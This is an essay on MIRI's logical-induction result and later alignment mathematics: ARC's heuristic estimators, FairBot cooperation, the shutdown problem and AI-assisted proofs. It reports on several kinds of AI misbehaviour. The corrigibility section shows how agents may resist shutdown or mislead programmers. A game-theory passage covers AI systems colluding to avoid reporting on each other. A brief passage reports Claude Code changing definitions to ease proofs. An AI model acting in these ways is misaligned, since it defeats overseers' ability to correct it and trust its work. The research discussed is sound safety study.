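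Soares added that MIRI studied logical uncertainty because it expected a broad understanding of how a system reasons to help with many kinds of failure, not because it had a particular disaster in mind. That is a reasonable motive for basic science, but it makes the research very hard to judge by its results, because nobody can point to a particular failure that the theory should have prevented by now.

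Jessica Taylor, who had helped find the core of logical induction, also wrote about MIRI's motives, in an account that MIRI recommended in its *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017). She distinguished reasoning that a system's designers understand from reasoning that the system produces for itself, which by default they don't understand. The designers of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, understood how it searched through moves and trained by playing against itself, but not, step by step, how its trained networks judged a position.

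Taylor's distinction shows why logical induction is hard to apply to current AI. People can read LIA's rules for setting prices and limiting traders. They also understand the procedure for training a large language model, but nearly all the reasoning that anyone worries about is learned rather than designed, so a theory of how to design a reasoner is little help in understanding it.

The two sides didn't settle the argument. Five years later, in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) still described MIRI's approach as one of the "most controversial and ambitious" in AI safety.

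### MIRI changes direction

MIRI had the best reason to build on logical induction, but it was already spreading its effort more widely when the result came out. In May 2016, while Garrabrant and his colleagues were cleaning up the theory, MIRI announced a second research agenda, focused on machine learning. Open Philanthropy expected MIRI to spend a significant fraction of its time designing safe systems developed from existing methods.

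The timing means MIRI can't have added the new agenda out of disappointment with what followed from logical induction. Open Philanthropy wasn't confident that MIRI would do well at the new work. Apart from Taylor, a recent hire, MIRI's staff had very little hands-on experience with machine learning, and Open Philanthropy's advisers thought safety research would work best in close contact with the most advanced systems.

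After its 2017 grant, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years, which MIRI planned to spend on alignment research, a summer fellows programme, workshops for computer scientists and internships. Open Philanthropy wrote that its view of the basic arguments for and against this support had changed little. MIRI had shifted its main focus away from agent foundations around 2017, and in 2023 it put policy ahead of all its research.

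### Estimates without proof

The most substantial later work on a similar problem is Christiano's project on making estimates without proof, based at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where he worked until 2024. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu hoped the project might help people better check reasoning about complex questions, including some from modern machine learning that they expected would be impossible to prove formally.

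They start from a proof checker, a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and reports whether the proof is valid. Their proposed program, a heuristic estimator, takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess based on those arguments. It doesn't have to find the arguments itself.

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that the estimator should have:

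- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
- If someone proves that a quantity is at least zero, its estimate isn't negative.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change its estimates.
- Repeating arguments or changing their order makes no difference.
- If no argument connects two quantities, its estimate of their product is the product of its estimates.

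They knew of no estimator that had all six. A simple attempt takes the midpoint between the best proven upper and lower bounds. Suppose nobody can prove anything about two complicated claims, A and B. Exactly one of four cases holds: both are true, only A is, only B is, or neither is. The midpoint rule gives each case a probability of one half, so the four probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1. A bookmaker could run a Dutch book against anyone who bet at those odds.

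Christiano and colleagues suggested starting with boolean circuits, which compute an output bit from input bits through a fixed series of simple steps such as "and" and "or". The task is to estimate how often the output is 1 if the inputs are random. In one of their examples, the last step outputs 1 when two intermediate values differ. Treating every step as independent gives each of these values a 3/8 probability of being 1, so the estimate for the output is 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 47%. The true figure is 25%, because the two values share an input and often agree. A good estimator would correct its estimate when told about this connection between the values.

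Trying random inputs is enough to estimate the 25%, but it fails for rare events. Distinguishing a probability of 2<sup>−256</sup> from one of 2<sup>−512</sup> would take about 2<sup>256</sup> samples, whereas reasoning about the circuit's structure can sometimes do it quickly. This is a plausible route to safer AI, because testers can't try enough inputs to find a very rare failure in a neural network. A good enough estimate from the network's structure might show how likely that failure is.

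### How the estimators relate to logical induction

ARC's work resembles logical induction but doesn't derive from it. Christiano and colleagues credit the presumption of independence to a 2012 blog post in which Terence Tao says that we should expect events to behave as if they were independent when there is no obvious reason for them to be strongly correlated. In the thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Neyman also describes Tao's post as perhaps the closest earlier work outside the project. Christiano knew about logical induction from 2016, but he and his co-authors mention it mainly to explain what they want instead.

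Their example is the twin prime conjecture. Near x, about one number in ln x is prime. If we presume that n and n + 2 are prime independently of each other, we should expect about N/(ln N)<sup>2</sup> twin primes below N, a number that grows without limit. Someone who sees this argument should become much more confident in the conjecture, but a logical inductor would first have to see such arguments lead to accurate predictions many times.

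Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that mathematicians, much like the inductor, trust these arguments largely because the arguments have a good record. Their project is an attempt to write down the rules behind that success. They add that theories of inductive reasoning may help clarify the standards for judging an estimator. This modest role is the clearest one for logical induction in ARC's work.

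The project also faces an old problem from MIRI's research, that someone who chooses what to prove can mislead a reasoner. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and an estimator with no information about them puts their sum at 0. If A is 1 and the others are −1, the sum is −1, but a valid proof that A is 1 moves the estimate to 1, further from the truth. Christiano and colleagues expect that even an ideal estimator would sometimes make this kind of mistake, and that someone looking for misleading arguments could usually find some.

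In 2024, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* added the principle that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Its example is estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. With no other information, the estimator should count each digit as 4.5, for a total of 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. Before seeing that proof, the estimator should expect its later estimate to be 90, because if it expected a rise, it should already have raised its estimate.

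A logical inductor comes to trust its later beliefs in a similar way. But the 2024 paper bases its principle on a standard law of probability theory, under which a person's expectation of their future estimate should equal their present estimate.

This principle was hard to turn into a useful test, because an estimator could pass by recognising questions about its own later estimates and answering with its current estimate. Christiano and his co-authors therefore tried a condition without self-reference, requiring the estimator's errors to average to zero over many similar problems and to show no correlation with certain simple predictors.

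They first examined this condition for products of correlated random quantities that follow bell curves. They showed that finding an estimator of the simplest kind that meets the condition is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a large logic puzzle, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. They then examined the permanent, a number calculated from a square table in the same way as the determinant but without the minus signs. They found an estimator that met the condition, but it sometimes gave negative answers for tables of positive numbers, whose permanent is always positive. They concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed. In October 2024 they were still looking for a reasonable estimator, so the project had no finished method to apply to a neural network.

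## What does it show about alignment as a mathematical problem?

A theory that nobody can run could still show that the research approach behind it works. Logical induction seems to support two opposite conclusions about treating alignment as mathematics. Few people have argued for either conclusion from logical induction in particular, but several have argued for them in general terms.

### A hopeful reading and a doubtful one

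In 2014 MIRI could not say what would count as good beliefs about unproved claims. By September 2016 five people had produced a definition, an algorithm and a long list of theorems. An optimist could conclude that other vague questions about AI may also have mathematical answers.

The Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £15 million for research on controlling and aligning AI, has made a similar general argument. Its example is entropy, the measure of information that made information theory far easier to work on. The fund suspects that defining other intuitive ideas mathematically could suddenly make hard problems in AI security easier to solve.

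Entropy is a demanding comparison for logical induction. It sets the limit on how far anyone can compress a file without losing anything, so people use it without reading the proof. The logical induction criterion also replaced a vague idea with an exact one, but an engineer can't measure anything with it, and it puts no limit on how wrong a price can be on a given day. Garrabrant and colleagues claimed only to have taken a first step towards models of rational behaviour for agents that reason about themselves with limited powers of deduction.

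A skeptical reading is that MIRI solved the part of its agenda closest to existing mathematics without settling the parts closest to safety. Soares and Fallenstein anticipated some of this in 2014, when they wrote that a more intuitive list of alignment problems might put more weight on constraining AI systems and teaching them values. A mathematician who wants to do more of this work raises a similar worry in *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a Manifund funding request. The mathematician writes that theoretical AI safety lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs, and that nobody has a good mathematical definition of a safe AI system.

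Logical induction drew on existing mathematics, including proof theory, the betting argument for probability and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. But existing mathematics was not enough to settle the agenda's question about decision theory, which is still open despite a literature that goes back to Pascal.

Soares and Fallenstein never claimed that a theory of logical uncertainty would settle the parts closest to safety. They thought it seemed necessary for describing how an agent learns about a world that contains it, and for working out what would happen if the agent acted differently. A necessary step may not produce progress by itself, so ten years with few results don't refute them. The better evidence against them is that later progress near both problems didn't rely on logical induction. Oesterheld and colleagues, who were partly inspired by it, built a theory of choice that doesn't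 require working out what untaken actions would have led to, and Kusum's predictor uses an oracle instead of a market.

### The other problems on the list

We can learn little about a method from one success unless we also know how many attempts failed. MIRI's agenda is useful for this because Soares and Fallenstein listed its fourteen technical problems, in six areas, before anyone knew what would work.

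| Area | Goal in 2014 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | Say what an agent inside its world should learn, and find its goals in a changing picture of that world | Open; Kusum's predictor can model others like itself, but only with an uncomputable oracle |
| Decision theory | Say what would happen if a program acted differently | Open; Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the question |
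| Logical uncertainty | Find probabilities for sentences that a limited reasoner can approximate | Largely answered in 2016, with no guarantee for any given day |
| Vingean reflection | Find grounds for trusting a smarter successor | Partly answered for a reasoner's own later beliefs, open for a successor's actions |
| Error tolerance | Design agents that accept correction and have little side effect | No generally accepted definition |
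| Value specification | Design agents that learn what people want | No generally accepted definition, and one discouraging theorem |

Logical induction answers two of the agenda's fourteen questions, both about logical uncertainty. It also makes some progress on a third, the Löbian obstacle.

An agent that builds a successor would like to argue that the successor reasons as it does, that its own reasoning is sound, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem blocks this argument in formal logic. It states that if Peano arithmetic proves "if φ has a proof, then φ is true", then Peano arithmetic proves φ. An agent that could prove its own soundness for every sentence would therefore prove every sentence, including 1=2. A logical inductor avoids this problem because it trusts its later beliefs only approximately.

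The discouraging theorem about values is that behaviour alone can't reveal both what an agent believes and what it wants unless we make further assumptions, as *Math for AI safety* explains. For example, someone who walks past a restaurant may dislike the food or may believe the place is closed.

Mathematicians can do better if they already know what the agent wants. Suppose a doctor must choose between two treatments, each of which works only for a different one of two conditions. An observer varies the share of patients with the first condition, tells the doctor the share, and sees her switch treatments at 40%. The two treatments must look equally good to her at that point, so she must think the first is one and a half times as effective on its patients as the second is on the others. Richens and Everitt proved more generally that if an agent's goals are known and it responds almost perfectly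 to many such changes, its choices reveal an approximate causal model of its surroundings. Value learning needs a method for the reverse problem, in which the goals are unknown.

So researchers solved about one area in six, and they were working on the neighbouring areas in the same years. That success rate is a fairer measure of the approach than the 2016 theorem alone, but it understates what more effort might have achieved, because MIRI moved its main focus elsewhere around 2017 and very few people have worked on some of these problems since.

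### Programs that cooperate

The agenda's other promising result also came from Löb's theorem. In it, two programs play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each can read the other's code before it moves. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect against one whose code differed by a single space. In 2014, six researchers including Christiano, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky analysed a better program, FairBot, which cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it.

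Two FairBots seem stuck, since each is waiting for a proof about the other. But let φ be "both FairBots cooperate":

1. If φ has a proof, each FairBot eventually finds a proof that the other cooperates. Both then cooperate, so φ is true.
2. Peano arithmetic can carry out step 1 itself, so it proves "if φ has a proof, then φ is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, it proves φ. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

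A FairBot also never cooperates with a program that betrays it, provided that Peano arithmetic proves only true things about programs.

Most of the mathematics already existed. Löb's theorem was nearly sixty years old, and in 2004 Tennenholtz had defined equilibria between programs that read each other. The hard part was making the result practical. FairBot may search for proofs forever, so *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) limits the length of proof FairBot looks for and argues that two copies still cooperate if the limit is high enough. The paper appeared in a logic journal in 2019. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, found a gap in the published proof and suggested a repair, and Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis. Journal referees had missed the gap, so the long proofs in the logical induction paper, which no journal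 seems to have published, could have gaps too.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since proved a version of the cooperation result in Lean, so a computer has checked every step. They also settled one of the matchups that Critch and two co-authors had left open, DupocBot against CupodBot. DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

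If DupocBot finds a proof that CupodBot cooperates, then swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout gives an equally long proof that DupocBot defects. CupodBot finds that proof and defects, so DupocBot has proved something false, which is impossible in a sound system. So both searches must fail. DupocBot defects, and CupodBot cooperates and loses.

The argument is short because Duclaux and colleagues chose their definitions well. Critch and his co-authors had not specified a proof system. Duclaux and colleagues built one in which swapping the two words never changes the length of a proof, and their answer holds for that system.

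Duclaux and colleagues study cooperation because it can be harmful. If people ask one AI system to report on another and both would rather keep quiet, mutual cooperation means collusion. They proved that if each program can change its behaviour without the other noticing, the stable outcomes in pure strategies are those of the ordinary game, where both players defect. In their experiments with simple programs, more transparency between the players led to more cooperation. A designer who fears collusion might therefore limit what AI agents can learn about each other. This safety advice comes from a theorem, though the programs in the model are far simpler than any AI agent in use.

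### Learners that predict each other

The grain of truth problem concerns players who learn to predict one another. A player who starts with a list of possible opponents can learn to predict the real one if it is on the list. But the opponent is also learning from a list of its own, and a learner that considers everything on a list is usually too complicated to be on that list. Economists were studying the problem in the 1990s. In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein described a large class of strategies that includes the best strategies for players who use that class as their list of possible opponents.

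They used reflective oracles, the imaginary devices behind Kusum's predictor. Kusum explains that an ordinary oracle, which always gives a definite answer, wouldn't work. The best predictor of programs that can consult such an oracle needs a stronger oracle, the best predictor of programs with that stronger oracle needs one stronger still, and so on. A reflective oracle avoids this regress because it may answer at random in borderline cases.

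Logical induction, FairBot and the grain of truth solution each began with something that refers to itself: a price that depends on bets about the price, a proof about provers, or a predictor of predictors. In each case researchers found a point where the self-reference is consistent, and twentieth-century mathematics has very good methods for finding such points.

### An agent that accepts correction

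Work on corrigibility, an agent's readiness to let people correct it, has gone differently. Soares and Fallenstein asked what kind of reasoning would let an agent treat itself as incomplete and possibly dangerous. They made part of this question precise as the shutdown problem, which is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button but give it no reason to cause or prevent the press.

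Suppose an agent with a shutdown button expects 10 units of value from finishing its task. If shutting down when the button is pressed is worth 5 units, the agent has a reason to keep people from pressing it. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent has a reason to press the button itself. Stuart Armstrong proposed setting the value of shutting down to exactly what the agent would otherwise have expected, here 10. The agent then gains nothing by interfering, but it also gains nothing by repairing a broken button or making sure that programs it writes will respect the button. Soares and Fallenstein called the idea a partial solution.

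Other simple ideas failed. An agent that is unsure about morality and learns from people might still resist changes to how it learns. An agent penalized for deceiving its programmers has a reason to mislead them in ways the definition of deception doesn't cover.

The shutdown problem is about as precisely stated as the Benford test that Garrabrant started from. But nobody seems to have found a single condition, like the betting idea in logical induction, from which the other desired properties follow. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of corrigibility since 2014, and none has been generally accepted.

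One likely reason is that proofs correct mistakes about arithmetic. A reasoner that assigns the wrong probability to a theorem eventually sees a proof of it, and the criterion could rely on that. Nothing similar settles whether an agent has manipulated somebody, because that depends on what people would count as manipulation. Four cases are too few to establish this explanation, and three of them are well known because they succeeded. But it fits the table, where the areas about what an agent should want show the least progress.

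### If proofs become cheap

AI systems became much better at mathematics during 2026. In February eleven mathematicians published First Proof, a test of ten lemmas, the minor theorems that lead up to larger ones. No AI system came close to proving them all. On 1 August Willison (2026), who blogs about software and AI, linked to an OpenAI announcement that an internal version of its Astra model had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to OpenAI, the main results on these problems hadn't improved for at least a decade, and each solution cost less than $2,000. OpenAI published Lean files with the solutions. Willison pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

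The Lean files matter because nobody has to trust the model that wrote them. But *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) distinguishes writing a formal statement that captures what people mean from proving that statement, and Lean can check only the proof.

This limits an ambitious idea for controlling AI. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes requiring AI systems, even inscrutable ones, to prove that their recommended actions are safe, then checking the proofs on cheap, reliable hardware. The check would work even if a system was misaligned, because no system can prove a falsehood, however intelligent it is. But someone first has to specify what "safe" means, and the agenda's problems about values and correction are largely about how to do that.

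Proving the wrong statement is already a practical problem. The mathematician behind the Manifund request had seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. The mathematician proposes that a person write the definitions and theorems by hand, along with small test lemmas that a correct definition should satisfy. AI systems would then fill in most of the proofs, and a separate program would check that the finished file still proves the original statements. The mathematician has suggested this approach for logical induction, among other theories.

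Some researchers already divide the work like this. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the constructions and proofs, drafted the text, and wrote the Lean files. The human author chose the questions, selected results, edited the text, and checked the main definitions and statements.

By his own account, Garrabrant needed more than two and a half years to find the right thing to prove, and one day to prove the core of it with Taylor. This suggests that choosing the definition was the slow step even before machines could help with proofs, and that easier proofs would have saved him little time. According to Anthropic's (2026) summary, the mathematicians who set First Proof similarly said that most research consists of working out what the question is.

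Faster proofs would still have shortened the search. Many of Garrabrant's attempts failed, and the market criterion stood out in the end because of the theorems that followed from it. Someone who could get such theorems overnight could try twenty criteria and keep the one with the best consequences. This would help most where people agree on which consequences they want, as they roughly did for logical uncertainty, and less with corrigibility, where they agree less.

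It is also uncertain whether people will keep choosing the definitions. Willison cites Terence Tao's hope for a "big mathematics" in which humans do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work. But Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes cases in which AI systems formulate a conjecture, prove it and verify the proof with very little human help.

### Levine's invitation

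The clearest current example of the mathematical approach is *Math for AI safety*, which the mathematician Lionel Levine wrote to recruit colleagues and finished in September 2026. He asks for AI systems that are legible, steerable and cooperative, meaning that people can understand their internal workings, change their behaviour predictably, and expect good results when many of them interact. He chose these dry words because he thinks mathematicians could define and measure the properties.

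AI systems helped to write the problems as well as the paper. In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable produced about 200 pages of open problems in one night. Lionel Levine had GPT-5.6 Sol check whether each problem was open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety, and Sol found the gap in Critch's proof during this check. The problems that passed became the starting point for a public repository. When Levine announced it, he described more than 100 pages of AI-generated problems in eight research agendas.

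The paper sets out eight problems, several with a small first case to try. One, which follows from the gap, is to find how long the shortest proof of the conclusion of Löb's theorem can be when the premise has a proof of a given length. With an answer in explicit numbers, a programmer would know how high to set FairBot's limit. A newcomer could start by running the search on two simple programs and recording the limit at which they begin to cooperate.

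Another problem comes from an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, and the agent learned to move right and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Levine reduces the game to one dimension and puts the coin in a random place in a small share of training games. He asks for the probability that a small neural network learns "move right" instead of "go to the coin". For the simplest kind of policy, the answer depends on how the network's input represents the game and not on the network's random starting point. For ordinary networks, the question is open even with two neurons and no randomly placed coins.

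A third problem concerns concepts inside a network. Networks seem to store more concepts than they have dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Levine asks when a standard method recovers the true directions and when it merges two concepts that usually occur together.

Six of the eight problems are about trained neural networks, whereas none of the fourteen in MIRI's agenda was. This largely answers the old complaint that agent foundations had little to do with the AI people were building. The problems are also far better specified than MIRI's request for a "satisfactory" prior, so a person or a machine could tell when they had solved one.

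But none of the eight is about how to make an agent accept correction. A check for well-posed problems favours questions that existing mathematics can already express, and corrigibility as Soares and Fallenstein described it in 2014 would probably have failed it, as would logical uncertainty.
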